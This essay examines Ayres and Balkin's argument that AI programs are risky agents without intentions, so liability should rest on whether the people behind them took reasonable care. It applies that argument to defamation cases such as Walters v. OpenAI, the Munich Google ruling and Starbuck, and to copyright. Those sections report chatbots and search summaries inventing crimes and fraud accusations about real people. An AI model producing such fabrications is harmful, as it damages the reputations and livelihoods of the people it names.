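# Ayres and Balkin on AI programs as risky agents without intentions

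## From the substitution effect to a rule of objective standards

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) is a short essay by Yale Law School professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin about who should be responsible for harm caused by artificial intelligence. They argue that because AI programs have no intentions, courts and legislatures should stop looking for them and ask instead whether the people and companies behind a program behaved reasonably. Much of their thinking comes from an essay on robots that Balkin wrote in 2015. Ayres and Balkin summarised the argument on an Oxford University law faculty blog in July 2024, and the University of Chicago Law Review Online published the full essay that November.

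Ayres and Balkin start from the difficulty that many legal rules depend on a state of mind. Lawyers call the required state *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind", and distinguish several grades of it. Suppose a man pushes a flowerpot off his balcony and hits a neighbour. If he was aiming at her, he acted with purpose. If he only wanted to get rid of the pot but knew it would land on her, he acted with knowledge. If he knew that people often walk below and didn't bother to look, he was reckless. If he didn't think of the danger but any sensible person would have, he was negligent.

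Purpose, knowledge and recklessness are subjective standards because a court must determine what the defendant actually knew or wanted. Negligence is an objective standard because the court compares the defendant's conduct with that of a reasonable person, regardless of what the defendant was thinking. Strict liability is also objective, but harsher, because even great care is no defence. For example, if a tiger mauls someone, its keeper is liable however good the cage was.

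Suppose a car dealer's sales program tells a buyer that a used car has never been in a crash, when it has. Fraud generally requires that the seller knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. On Ayres and Balkin's view, the program does not have intentions as people do, and the dealer never saw the message, so neither would be liable under this rule. Ayres and Balkin therefore warn that a test of intention "might immunize the use of AI programs from liability".

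The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has also raised this worry. Its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) has a section on the mental element. Legal Cheek's news report *Should AI be given legal personhood* (2025) quotes the Commission's warning of "liability gaps" in which "no natural or legal person is liable", meaning neither a human being nor a company.

Not every lawyer finds the gap so alarming. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting of a statement on current English law, pointed out in the Law Gazette that in most real examples someone decided to deploy the AI, and that this person or organisation could be liable. That seems right for negligence, since the car dealer chose to use the program. But the dealer did not know about the lie, so the gap arises mainly under rules that require more than carelessness.

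### Balkin's reply to Calo

*The Path of Robotics Law* (Balkin, 2015) responds to *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015) by Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington. Calo looked for the "essential qualities" that make robots a distinct legal problem, much as cheap worldwide connection had made the internet one. He settled on embodiment (robots act on the physical world, so a software fault can break a leg), emergence (they do useful things that nobody could predict) and what he called social valence (people respond to them as if they were alive).

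Emergence causes most of the trouble for liability. Calo's example is a real program by the artist Darius Kazemi that bought random items on Amazon. Suppose it buys Nazi memorabilia in France, where that is illegal. A criminal court would ask what Kazemi intended or knew. A court hearing a tort claim (a claim for compensation for a private wrong) would ask what he should have foreseen. Neither question has a good answer when the system is meant to surprise its owner, and Calo described the result as a victim without a perpetrator.

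Calo expected the law to respond by relying less on mens rea. Legislatures might make it a minor offence to deploy a technology capable of a particular harm, if that harm then occurred. Tort law might focus less on whether anyone foresaw the injury and more on keeping risk at a tolerable level. Part of the move toward objective standards was therefore already in Calo's article. But Calo rejected Samir Chopra and Laurence White's proposal, in a 2011 book, that the law treat software as though it had intentions. He objected that this pretence sometimes serves the law's purposes and sometimes hinders them, and that Chopra and White offered no theory for telling when it does either.

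Balkin admired the article but disagreed with its method, because he did not think that a technology has essential qualities that lawyers can list and then regulate. He wrote that thirty years earlier, people might have called the ability to make a call away from home the essence of a cell phone, but by 2015 that was far from its main use. In 1991, the internet's defining features seemed to be anonymity and the ability to get around borders. By 1999, it was clear that governments could control much of its traffic and that its anonymity was weaker than people had thought.

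Balkin made the same point about physical injury. As Calo himself explained, American courts had limited software makers' liability for purely economic losses, and Congress had shielded websites from liability for what their users post. Hardly anyone thinks of suing Microsoft when Word freezes and loses a manuscript, for example. Balkin argued that a robot that breaks bones seems to pose a new kind of problem as much because of those earlier legal choices as because of the robot. A trading program can wreck a securities market without physically injuring anyone, and the legal problem is just as hard.

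If a technology's important features lie in how people use it on one another, then the legal question is also about people. Balkin framed it as how to allocate rights and duties among human beings when robots and AI programs create benefits or cause injuries.

That allocation is hard for two reasons. The first is that software can be unpredictable. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig had coined the phrase "code is law", meaning that software can constrain people as effectively as a statute does. Balkin reversed the phrase, arguing that a system that learns may escape the expectations of everyone involved, and then "code is lawless". The second reason is that many people contribute to the product. One company makes the hardware, another makes the operating system, and others write programs and add-ons, while updates arrive over the internet without the owner noticing. A bug can emerge from the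 combination of these layers without any one person having written it. Balkin's list of possible defendants includes the owner, the operator, the retailer, the designers and the programmers.

Balkin then asked how much fault to require of them. The case is easy when someone programs a robot to hurt a person, but in most other cases nobody will have intended the harm or known it was coming. Negligence helps only somewhat, because even though any new technology can be expected to hurt somebody eventually, a given retailer or programmer may have had no way to foresee this injury happening in this way. Liability without fault would reach all of them, but Balkin worried that it might stifle innovation in a young field and might be the wrong tool for criminal law.

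### The substitution effect

Balkin's second, broader problem is what he named the substitution effect, in which people put robots and AI programs in the place of living things, especially other people. The substitution is partial. Someone may treat a robot as a person for one purpose and as an object for another, and can drop the comparison whenever it becomes inconvenient. Balkin compared this to a substitute teacher, who takes the class but probably doesn't get the regular teacher's pension.

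Sometimes the substitution is emotional and almost instinctive. A patient blames the surgical robot for a botched operation. A soldier mourns a bomb-disposal robot as a comrade. Unlike a microphone, a companion robot makes its owner feel betrayed when it sends their personal data to a company.

At other times it is deliberate. A government may prefer robot soldiers because they have no families and don't come home in body bags, so it loses less political support when they are destroyed. A company may prefer robot workers because they won't join a union or need coffee breaks. Balkin likened this to buying margarine in the hope of getting all the benefits of butter and none of the drawbacks. Legal responsibility is one of the drawbacks of working through human beings, and a business might hope to avoid it too.

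Balkin predicted that people would claim credit and legal protection for what their robots do well, but deny responsibility when the robots destroy property, make threats or defame someone. A company will play down how little anyone steered its program if the program invents a valuable drug, but insist that nobody could have foreseen the result if it injures a customer. Balkin thought the law should expect this opportunism and allocate the benefits and the blame according to some rational plan.

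Lawmakers can also substitute deliberately. Balkin suggested that they might impute mens rea to a robot or algorithm as a legal fiction, a statement that a court treats as true because it is useful. Many rules hold one person liable only if someone else has committed a wrong. An accomplice is liable only if there is a main offender, and an employer is liable for an employee's wrong only if the employee committed one. If the wrong requires a state of mind and a program did the act, these rules have no wrong to build on. The fiction attributes the missing state of mind to the program so that a court can hold the owner, operator or designer liable. Balkin also saw such fictions as a way to keep old doctrines working until lawmakers have something better.

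This is close to the pretence that Calo warned against. I think most readers of Balkin would agree on the best defence of it, which is that a judge who knowingly uses a fiction is not mistaken about the machine.

Balkin does not spell out that defence, and it leaves open Calo's question of when the fiction helps and when it gets in the way.

Balkin's examples of substitution in literature include the Golem of Prague, the clay servant that a rabbi brings to life in Jewish legend. Like a program in Balkin's view, the golem acts in the world, but the person to question about its acts is the one who made it and gave it orders. In *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data*, a lecture published as an essay in 2017, Balkin (2016) named the "homunculus fallacy", the mistaken belief that a little person with good or bad intentions sits inside the machine. He compared the harms of algorithms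 to pollution, where a business leaves others to bear the damage it causes, and concluded that the laws of robotics should bind the people and organisations that use robots. Ayres and Balkin quote his shortest statement of this view, "the problem isn't the robots; it's the humans", in a draft of the 2024 essay.

### The thesis of 2024

The later essay turns this outlook into a rule. Many areas of law, including free speech, copyright and criminal law, make liability depend on intention. Today's AI programs lack intentions of the human kind (a premise that some scholars dispute), so a test of intention could let people escape liability by acting through a program. The program itself is not the responsible party, because it is a technology that some people use with effects on others. Ayres and Balkin therefore propose treating it as an agent in the legal sense, someone who acts on behalf of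 another person (the principal), as an estate agent does when selling a house for its owner. Because this agent creates risks but has no intentions, the law should hold it to objective standards. In practice, this means requiring the people behind it to take reasonable care and reduce risk by a reasonable amount.

Ayres and Balkin use the word "agent" more loosely than the AI industry does. In the industry, it usually means a program that takes actions, such as buying, messaging or running code, with little or no human review of each step. Ayres and Balkin also include chatbots that only answer questions.

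Ayres and Balkin describe three ways to hold a human being responsible for what a program does. The most direct is the rule that principals answer for what agents do on their behalf, which lawyers call vicarious liability, or *respondeat superior*. A pizza shop pays when its driver knocks down a cyclist on a delivery, even if the shop chose and trained the driver carefully. By analogy, people who use AI should be responsible when the risks of using it come true.

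A principal can also be at fault for poor training or supervision, as when a shop sends out an incompetent driver. A business that uses a badly trained program would be liable on this ground, and the developer that designed or trained it might be too. For developers, Ayres and Balkin borrow the risk-utility test from the law of defective products, which weighs the harm a safer design would have prevented against the cost of that design. A power saw without a blade guard, for example, fails the test because a guard costs little compared with the injuries it would prevent.

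The remaining route covers those who host a program for others to use. If a reasonable person would know that the program may cause harm, the host has a duty to make it reasonably safe in ordinary circumstances.

The pizza shop is liable even without any fault of its own, while the host is liable only for failing to take reasonable care. Ayres and Balkin count both kinds of liability as objective standards and allow for either.

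The essay offers courts two strategies for applying such standards. A court can ascribe an intention to the actor, whether or not the actor really had it, or it can apply a standard of conduct and ignore the actor's real intentions. Contract law already does something like this. A man who signs away his car as a private joke has still sold it if a reasonable buyer would have taken him seriously.

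The ascribed intention is the shakier of the two. Ayres and Balkin want courts to presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. In support they cite the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, which treats a person who acts knowing that a result is certain or substantially certain as having wanted it. But that rule depends on what the person knew, and it covers only results that are at least nearly certain. Many results are foreseeable without being nearly certain, so the proposal is much broader than its precedent. Ayres and Balkin would ascribe intentions only "where necessary", but they don't say when that is, which leaves Calo's old objection unanswered. This may not matter much in practice, since in the two applications they work through, defamation and copyright, liability depends almost entirely on whether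 human beings acted reasonably.

### No discount for using a machine

Ayres and Balkin respond to the substitution effect by arguing that people should not be able to get "a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human agent". For example, if a shop's ordering program buys ten thousand umbrellas from a supplier's sales program overnight, the shop's owner cannot get out of the contract by proving that she was asleep. Ayres and Balkin cite a Connecticut statute under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did.

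The law on this point has been less settled than the example suggests. Calo records that the commission behind the Uniform Commercial Code, a model commercial law for American states, added language on electronic agents in 2003 and withdrew it in 2011 after opposition from states and industry. He also thought it was still an open question in contract law how much a person must intend before a bargain made by a program binds them.

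Fiduciary services are the other example. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, who must put another person's interests first, and the law holds fiduciaries to the highest standard of care. A firm that uses an AI program to manage its clients' savings still owes them the same loyalty and care, and must train and maintain the program to meet that standard.

Ayres and Balkin go beyond this principle of equal treatment when a rule requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness of a human being. If someone uses AI, they would ask only whether the people who designed, maintained and implemented the program acted reasonably.

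| What the rule requires before a human is liable | What the proposal requires when AI is used |
| --- | --- |
| Purpose, knowledge or recklessness | Lack of reasonable care by the people behind the program |
| Negligence | The same |
| Breach of a fiduciary's duty of highest care | The same |
| Harm alone (strict liability) | The same |

Only the top row changes, and it changes to the disadvantage of the user of AI. In the car dealer example, a human salesman who carelessly repeats a false history of the car, believing it, has not committed fraud, although he may be liable under some other rule. If a program makes the same statement because the dealer set it up carelessly, that carelessness would be enough for liability under the same fraud rule. This is stricter than treating humans and machines alike. Ayres and Balkin defend the difference by arguing that subjective standards exist to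 protect human liberty, which a program does not have.

They also point to a similar bill, the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, which Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner introduced in December 2023. For the securities law violations it covers, the bill would replace the mens rea requirement with strict liability, unless the person responsible took reasonable steps to prevent the violation.

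It is less clear how far the stricter rule should reach. Ayres and Balkin list criminal law among the fields where intention causes problems, and read literally, their rule would let a court convict a careless developer of an offence that otherwise requires purpose. They do not work through a criminal case, and Balkin's own doubts in 2015 about criminal liability without fault suggest some caution. The effect is easier to see in civil cases. Wherever a rule now requires mens rea, a company would take on more legal risk by using a program than by employing a person for the same job. This fits the essay's aims, since Ayres and Balkin count the choice to use AI at all among the risks the law should regulate.

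## When a chatbot falsely accuses someone

Ayres and Balkin first work through a case of false accusation. A user asks a language model to list all the crimes someone committed, and the model lists crimes that never happened, with a date for each. People in the industry call such inventions hallucinations. The accused person could lose a job over the list, but a claim for defamation (harming someone's reputation with a false statement) can depend on a state of mind that nobody had.

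In American defamation law, how much fault a plaintiff must prove depends on whether the plaintiff is a private person or a public figure. A private person usually has to show only negligence. If a newspaper wrongly reports that a baker poisoned a customer, the baker can win by showing that a careful editor would have checked. A public figure, such as a senator or a film star, must prove "actual malice". In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court defined this as knowing that a statement was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was, regardless of any spite.

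The usual justification for this rule is that people would otherwise be afraid to speak, which lawyers call a chilling effect. A reporter with a true story about a senator taking bribes might drop it if one honest mistake could ruin the paper. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Court applied the same reasoning to criminal prosecutions for online threats. Prosecutors must show at least recklessness, meaning that the defendant was aware others could find the messages threatening and sent them anyway. Justice Elena Kagan explained that people may keep quiet about things they have every right to say because they don't know where the legal line falls, fear that a court will get it wrong, or want to avoid legal costs. The Court accepted that its standard would let some real threats go unpunished.

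Ayres and Balkin argue that this justification fails for AI. Today's programs have no personal autonomy or political liberty to protect, and they don't self-censor for fear of being sued. So no interest of the speaker outweighs the harm to the person accused.

The First Amendment, the American guarantee of free speech, protects listeners as well as speakers, and it protects advertising mainly because customers want the information. Ayres and Balkin argue that the level of protection is generally the same whether a court starts from the speaker's rights or the listener's. For example, a newspaper that knowingly lies about a senator is liable even if its readers would like to hear the lie.

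This reply isn't enough to support the negligence standard that Ayres and Balkin want. It shows only that listeners' rights don't give a speaker more protection than the actual malice rule does. If the level of protection is the same, a court that protected chatbots for the sake of their users would apply the actual malice rule. Ayres and Balkin add that a program has no subjective intentions to examine. That is true on their premises, but the company's employees have intentions that a court could examine.

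### Can the company be chilled?

The main argument has a similar weakness. Ayres and Balkin insist that human beings are always the real parties in interest, and fear of lawsuits can certainly chill the people who run an AI company. The company that publishes The New York Times was a defendant in *Sullivan*. A company has no personal autonomy either, but the rule protects it because fear of lawsuits affects what its editors print.

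An AI company worried about liability would probably add filters. Suppose a voter asks whether a candidate has been convicted of fraud. The safest program for the company would refuse to answer even if the conviction is real, and the voter would not learn a useful fact.

The German law firm Grünecker made a version of this objection in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), warning that treating every generated answer as the provider's own statement could encourage "overly restrictive content moderation". In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, argues more broadly against new rules for new technology because he thinks such rules stifle experimentation and entrench the biggest companies. He wants courts to rely on old, general principles instead. Negligence is one of those principles, so his argument does little to weaken Ayres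 and Balkin's proposal.

Ayres and Balkin propose a negligence standard to avoid "chilling useful innovations". This has an advantage over strict liability: a company that has taken reasonable care would pay nothing even if its model's output defames someone, so it has less reason to block true answers. But a careful newspaper would also pay nothing under a negligence rule, and the Supreme Court still thought such a rule too dangerous for criticism of public officials. Ayres and Balkin need some further reason to treat an AI company differently from a newspaper.

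### A defective product

Ayres and Balkin reject the comparison with journalism, even for private plaintiffs, whom it might help. Under that comparison, the baker's lawyer would ask whether the journalist investigated the poisoning before writing about it. Ayres and Balkin think this is the wrong question about a language model, which predicts text in response to a prompt and was never built to research a topic first. They would ask instead whether its designers were negligent in designing and training it, as a court would ask about a power saw.

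Designers must take care in choosing training material, build in filters that detect potentially harmful output, test the model thoroughly, and keep updating it as new problems appear. If a model has an elevated risk of defaming people, they must warn its users, but a warning does not excuse a careless design. Designers must also plan for foreseeable misuse, since some users will try to defame people on purpose.

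Often several companies share this work. One may build the underlying model, another may train it further for a particular job, and a third may offer it to the public. Ayres and Balkin would give each a duty that fits its role, as the law does with companies that jointly make a consumer product. For example, a company that adapts a general model for checking prospective tenants might have to test whether it invents criminal records, because the company knows what landlords will ask.

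A user who publishes a model's output can be liable too. If the user is another AI program, Ayres and Balkin would apply the product approach again. If the user is human, they would keep the ordinary law of defamation and add two rules. Under one of them, someone who writes a prompt to get defamatory material about a public figure, "whether or not it is true", would count as acting with actual malice. This changes little, because a person who doesn't care whether an accusation is true is already reckless.

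The other rule, which is more of a departure, would require users to take reasonable care in writing prompts, verify the answers, and refrain from publishing what they should know is false. Ayres and Balkin don't limit this duty to statements about private people. A blogger who carelessly posts a chatbot's claim about a senator could then be liable for negligence, though *Sullivan* would still protect one who carelessly repeats a rumour from a bar. This is an odd result, since Ayres and Balkin think subjective standards exist to protect human liberty. They expect the duty to relax once models are reliable enough to trust.

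The essay leaves out Section 230, the 1996 statute that shields websites from liability for their users' posts. In *AI and Liability* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes the key phrase, which covers information from "another information content provider". He argues that Google's AI summaries differ from ordinary search results because they rewrite other people's words, much as a newspaper article does. The omission matters because if a court disagreed and applied the statute, the company would win without anyone examining the design of its AI.

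### Walters v. OpenAI

The essay's real example of an invented accusation comes from a lawsuit that Mark Walters, an American radio host and gun rights advocate, filed against OpenAI in 2023. A Georgia court ruled against him in May 2025.

The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group whose board included Riehl. According to the ABA Journal, the program first replied that it could not open the link. After more questions, it produced a summary in which Walters was accused of embezzling the group's money. Riehl found within about an hour and a half that this was false, and he never published it.

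The first of the court's three independent grounds for its decision was that the output had no defamatory meaning. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if a reader could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about the plaintiff. Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before and had received repeated warnings about this. He also knew that the lawsuit was more recent than the program's training data. The court concluded that a reasonable reader in his position would not have believed the summary without checking.

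The second ground was fault. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, the court found that Walters had no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. He argued instead that OpenAI was negligent to release a program it knew would make things up. The court answered that this would be strict liability, because a developer would have to pay for every mistake "no matter the care it took". It also found that Walters was a public figure and that OpenAI had not acted with actual malice. OpenAI's expert had testified, without contradiction, that the company's efforts to reduce errors and warn users were "industry-leading".

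The third ground was that Walters had suffered no loss, as he admitted at his deposition. He could not get punitive damages because he had never asked for a retraction. Presumed damages, which a court awards without proof of loss, would have required actual malice.

On negligence, the ruling comes fairly close to what Ayres and Balkin want. The judge spoke of a reasonable publisher, but the evidence that mattered was about design and warnings. AEI, an American think tank, published a defence of the ruling, arguing that it gives every AI company a reason to make efforts similar to OpenAI's. A post on Goldman's blog expressed doubts about measuring OpenAI against the industry, because the company is so large that it essentially sets the standard it has to meet. The risk-utility test would help with that, since a design can fail the test even if the whole industry uses it. But Walters would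 probably have lost under that test too, because he offered no evidence of a safer design.

Ayres and Balkin would not let a warning excuse a careless design, but in Georgia the warnings helped to defeat the claim before the court reached the question of care. Walters had objected to this in a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), which called OpenAI "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip" who spreads a story while admitting that it may be untrue. His objection is good in general but was weak in this case, because the only person who saw the accusation didn't believe it. The lawyer Nataly Tedone, in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (2026), doubts that disclaimers will keep working as people come to trust AI more. Someone who has relied on a chatbot every day for a year may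 well believe its accusation despite a disclaimer.

### Google's summaries in Munich

A German court took a much harder line on 28 May 2026, in a case brought by a Munich publishing house and its subsidiary. When someone typed the name of the publisher's online shop into Google, it suggested adding the German word for "scam". Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above the results, then answered yes and described how the publisher supposedly lured customers into subscriptions. The first source it listed was a law firm's warning about a different company, which did not mention the publisher.

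The regional court, LG München I (2026), held that the summary was Google's own statement. German law normally treats a search engine as an indirect contributor to what other websites say. It is liable only after someone points out an obvious violation. But here the program had organised the material in its own way and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the program, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

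Google replied that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court compared the summary to a newspaper headline, for which the publisher is liable even if the article corrects it. Google's summary gave no hint that it might be unreliable, and the court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link. ChatGPT, by contrast, repeatedly warned Riehl, so the two courts disagree less on this point than their results suggest.

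The Munich court did not need to find fault, because the publisher sought an order to stop the statements rather than damages. A claim for damages in German tort law would ordinarily require intention or negligence. The court granted most of the order as an interim injunction, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Because it required no fault, the ruling is stricter than Ayres and Balkin's negligence rule, but it is also less costly, since Google had to stop repeating particular falsehoods, not compensate anyone.

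Part of the court's reasoning closely matches the worry about liability gaps. If Google were responsible only for obvious violations, the publisher might have had nobody to sue, because the linked websites had never made the accusation and Google could have said it was not obviously false. The court treated this gap as a reason to hold Google directly responsible.

The court also addressed the chilling argument, which Google's lawyers made at the hearing when they said that liability would make AI in search engines impossible. It found that they had done nothing to substantiate this. The court accepted that Google can invoke freedom of expression, but gave that interest less weight because the opinion in the summary came from an algorithm and expressed no conviction that anyone at Google had formed. Ayres and Balkin lacked this kind of reason for treating an AI company differently from a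 newspaper. But it leaves out readers, who may want a true answer whether or not anyone at Google believes it.

Schneier thinks liability could make many current uses of AI commercially unviable, and he is willing to accept some of that loss. He thinks the German ruling, if it holds, could devastate AI Overviews, but he would count it as a good outcome if the ruling forced Google to make harmful errors extremely rare. He estimates that Google produces 16,000 erroneous summaries every second, though he assumes that every search produces a summary, and most of those errors harm nobody.

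The Munich court also undermines part of Ayres and Balkin's contrast with journalists. It pointed out that Google could check a summary against the pages it was based on. This basic source checking is much easier to demand of a program that draws on particular web pages than of the chatbot in the 2024 essay. It fits within the duty to design good filters that Ayres and Balkin describe, but a plaintiff could also describe it as what any editor does.

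Other German courts have moved in the same direction. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, an article on Oxford's law faculty blog, Vetrugno (2026) cites rulings in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, including one in Hamburg about a chatbot's fabrication, and sees the courts converging. The Hamm ruling can be appealed to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. But four days after the Munich decision, a Berlin court refused to treat AI search summaries as the operator's own commercial communication. Grünecker reports that the court thought users understand them as summaries of other people's websites. The Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, so it does not directly contradict the Munich decision on defamation.

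### The American suits against Google

In the United States, the activist Robby Starbuck got further than Walters. His complaint lists 22 false outputs from Google's AI tools between August and October 2025, including invented criminal convictions and accusations of sexual assault. Google does not claim they are true. In July 2026, the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*.

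The decision is limited because, at this stage, the judge had to accept Starbuck's allegations as true and ask only whether he could conceivably win. Google assumed for the sake of argument that an AI output can be defamatory. It contested damages, publication to other people and actual malice, but did not raise Section 230. The judge wrote that the motion did not require a deep look at the new questions about AI.

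Starbuck is trying to prove part of his case with the chatbot's words. According to his complaint, Google's AI admitted that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and that it was deliberately biased against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Clay Calvert's *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (2026) discusses this as a way to prove actual malice. Google answered the user figure by noting that, by Starbuck's own account, the program routinely produces false statements about him. Google's response seems right. Treating the program as an insider confessing to a plot is a good example of what Balkin called the homunculus fallacy.

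Starbuck's complaints to Google are better evidence. He alleges that he alerted the company publicly in December 2023 and again in February 2024, and that its legal department received letters from him in July and August 2025. If so, people at Google knew of the problem, and a court can apply a subjective standard to them. This narrows the gap that worries Ayres and Balkin, because a company cannot plead ignorance forever, but it does not close the gap. The first false statement comes before any complaint, and an employee who knows that a model has invented one crime may not know that it will invent a different one.

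James Keene, an author who says he is a former FBI operative, makes a similar allegation. In September 2026, a federal judge in Illinois let part of his suit against Google proceed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene alleges in his amended complaint that AI Overviews included the claim that he was serving a life sentence, and that false claims about him kept appearing there long after he told Google they were wrong.

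Wolf River Electric, a solar power company in Minnesota, may give the negligence rule a better test. It sued in March 2025, alleging that Google's AI falsely told people the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. In *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, explained why this case is considerably stronger than earlier ones. Wolf River appears not to be a public figure, so it would not have to prove actual malice, and it seems to have evidence of losses. One customer allegedly cancelled a $150,000 contract because of what Google told them, and the company puts its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million. In January 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court. The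 judge did not rule on whether Google had been careless.

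## When a model copies protected work

Ayres and Balkin also apply their argument to copyright. American copyright law makes people liable for copying a protected work whether or not they meant to infringe. A novelist who sues over a copied chapter therefore does not have to prove what the copier knew, as a senator suing a publisher over a false accusation would. Ayres and Balkin cite the litigation over George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord", in which the court accepted that Harrison had reused the tune of an older hit subconsciously but still held him liable.

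AI makes it easier to infringe copyright by accident. Issues in Science and Technology's *Who Is Responsible for AI Copyright Infringement?* describes an imaginary songwriter, Shane, who asks the chatbot Claude for love-song lyrics and posts the song on YouTube. He doesn't notice that the words resemble Taylor Swift's "Love Story", and he could owe tens of thousands of dollars.

Intention still affects how much an infringer pays. Instead of proving a loss, a copyright owner can ask for statutory damages. Under the U.S. Code (2025), the court can award $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, or up to $150,000 if the owner proves that the infringement was wilful. Stahl and Tashman explain in *Statutory Damages* that an infringer who proves innocence can get the minimum lowered to $200.

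If a model reproduced 1,000 novels, the company that runs it would owe between $750,000 and $30 million for ordinary infringement, and up to $150 million if the infringement was wilful. Among the awards Sprigman (2024) collected, the most common was $750 per work, the bottom of the range, and more than half were below $6,000. But nearly a fifth were above $30,000, which the statute allows only for wilful infringement.

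Intention also matters when one party helps another infringe. A company that deliberately encourages its customers to copy songs is liable for contributory infringement, even if it never copies a song itself.

Ayres and Balkin argue that a language model has no intentions, so it cannot infringe wilfully or encourage anyone else to infringe. They would ask whether the particular people who designed and used it acted reasonably.

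This is hard to reconcile with Ayres and Balkin's own proposal that courts presume a program intends the foreseeable consequences of what it does. Anyone who trains a model on novels can foresee that it will sometimes reproduce passages from them. The presumption would therefore make the copying intentional and expose the company to the $150 million maximum, perhaps even if the company had taken great care. They may think it unnecessary to ascribe an intention here, but they don't explain why, and the presumption would have a large and easily measured effect in copyright.

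The gap they describe may also be smaller than it looks. Samuelson and Wheatland cite a 2005 appeals court ruling that constructive knowledge, meaning what a person should have known, is enough for wilfulness, so this part of the test is already partly objective. And the people who choose a model's training data do have intentions, which a court can examine in the usual way.

### Licences and the safe harbour

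The simplest way to avoid infringement is to get permission. Some AI companies already negotiate licences with copyright owners or use openly licensed datasets. Ayres and Balkin suggest that the industry could also set up a collective body like ASCAP or BMI, which license the public performance of music on behalf of many songwriters. A café pays for a blanket licence and doesn't have to find the composer of every song it plays.

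Ayres and Balkin doubt that licensing training data the way music is licensed would be enough. Music licensing works partly because a few large companies own much of the music, whereas training data includes work by many small producers and authors abroad, as well as orphan works, whose owners nobody can find. A large publisher might also refuse, because letting a model produce endless new songs that compete with its own is much more threatening than letting a café play an existing one. Some of the biggest AI companies already have licences to their users' data and may not want to share it with competitors.

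The alternative is fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, how much the defendant took and the effect on the original's market. A use that serves a new purpose, which lawyers call transformative, is more likely to qualify. A court normally compares one use with one original, such as a parody with the song it mocks. Ayres and Balkin argue that this comparison makes little sense for a program that can endlessly recombine everything in its training data.

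Ayres and Balkin would make the fair use defence depend on whether the company had taken reasonable steps to reduce the risk of copying. They compare this to a safe harbour, a rule that protects anyone who meets certain conditions. A company that had taken those steps would have a defence even if its model still produced some copies.

One step would be to filter outputs so that the model cannot return large chunks of its training material or anything substantially similar. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, already lets users block suggestions that match public code, and YouTube can detect copyrighted material in uploaded videos. AI developers have an advantage in filtering because they necessarily had access to the works they trained on.

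Companies would also filter prompts. When Ayres and Balkin wrote, Claude accepted documents of up to 75,000 words, so a user could paste in a whole novel and ask for a sequel. A filter might block prompts that contain unlicensed works from the training data. Finally, companies might have to update their filters and remove content when copyright owners ask, much as websites take down infringing uploads under the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA).

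These filters would be easier to build for exact copies than for works that are only similar. A program can check whether Shane's lyrics contain a line from "Love Story", but juries disagree about whether two songs are substantially similar. Strict filters would also block some lawful uses. A student who pasted in a chapter to ask about its imagery would probably be making fair use of it, but the prompt filter could block her request. Ayres and Balkin accept that filters will be imperfect and ask only for a reasonable reduction in risk.

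### More lenient than the present law

The proposal would relieve AI companies of some of the liability they now face. Suppose a company installs good filters, but a user still gets a chapter of a living author's novel out of its model. If a court today decided that this copy was not fair use, the company would have to pay however careful it had been, whereas under the safe harbour the author would get nothing.

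This is hard to reconcile with the essay's principle that nobody should get a reduced duty of care by using a machine. A company whose model reproduced an old hit could escape liability by pointing to its filters, while Harrison could not have escaped it by proving that he had tried hard to be original. Ayres and Balkin could reply that good filters would protect many authors who could never afford to sue, which may be worth more than damages for the few who can. That is a reasonable trade, but it still lowers the duty of care for those who use a machine.

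Whether the proposal is lenient overall depends on what courts would otherwise decide. If courts hold that training is fair use regardless of precautions, requiring filters as a condition would make the law stricter.

Ayres and Balkin call their copyright safe harbour analogous to a provision in the Senate's 2023 bill on AI in finance. Both would impose strict liability with an exception for anyone who took reasonable steps. But the bill would apply strict liability where the law now requires a guilty mind, so it would make defendants worse off. Copyright law already imposes strict liability, so the safe harbour would make defendants better off.

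### Anthropic and Meta

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on whether companies could train models on books without permission. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) stresses that both decisions depended on the evidence in each case.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use. Anthropic had filtered both users' prompts and the model's answers, and the plaintiffs did not allege that any infringing copy of their books had reached a user. Alsup said they would have had a different case if one had. The precautions helped Anthropic in roughly the way Ayres and Balkin want, by keeping copies out of the outputs, but Alsup did not make them a condition of fair use.

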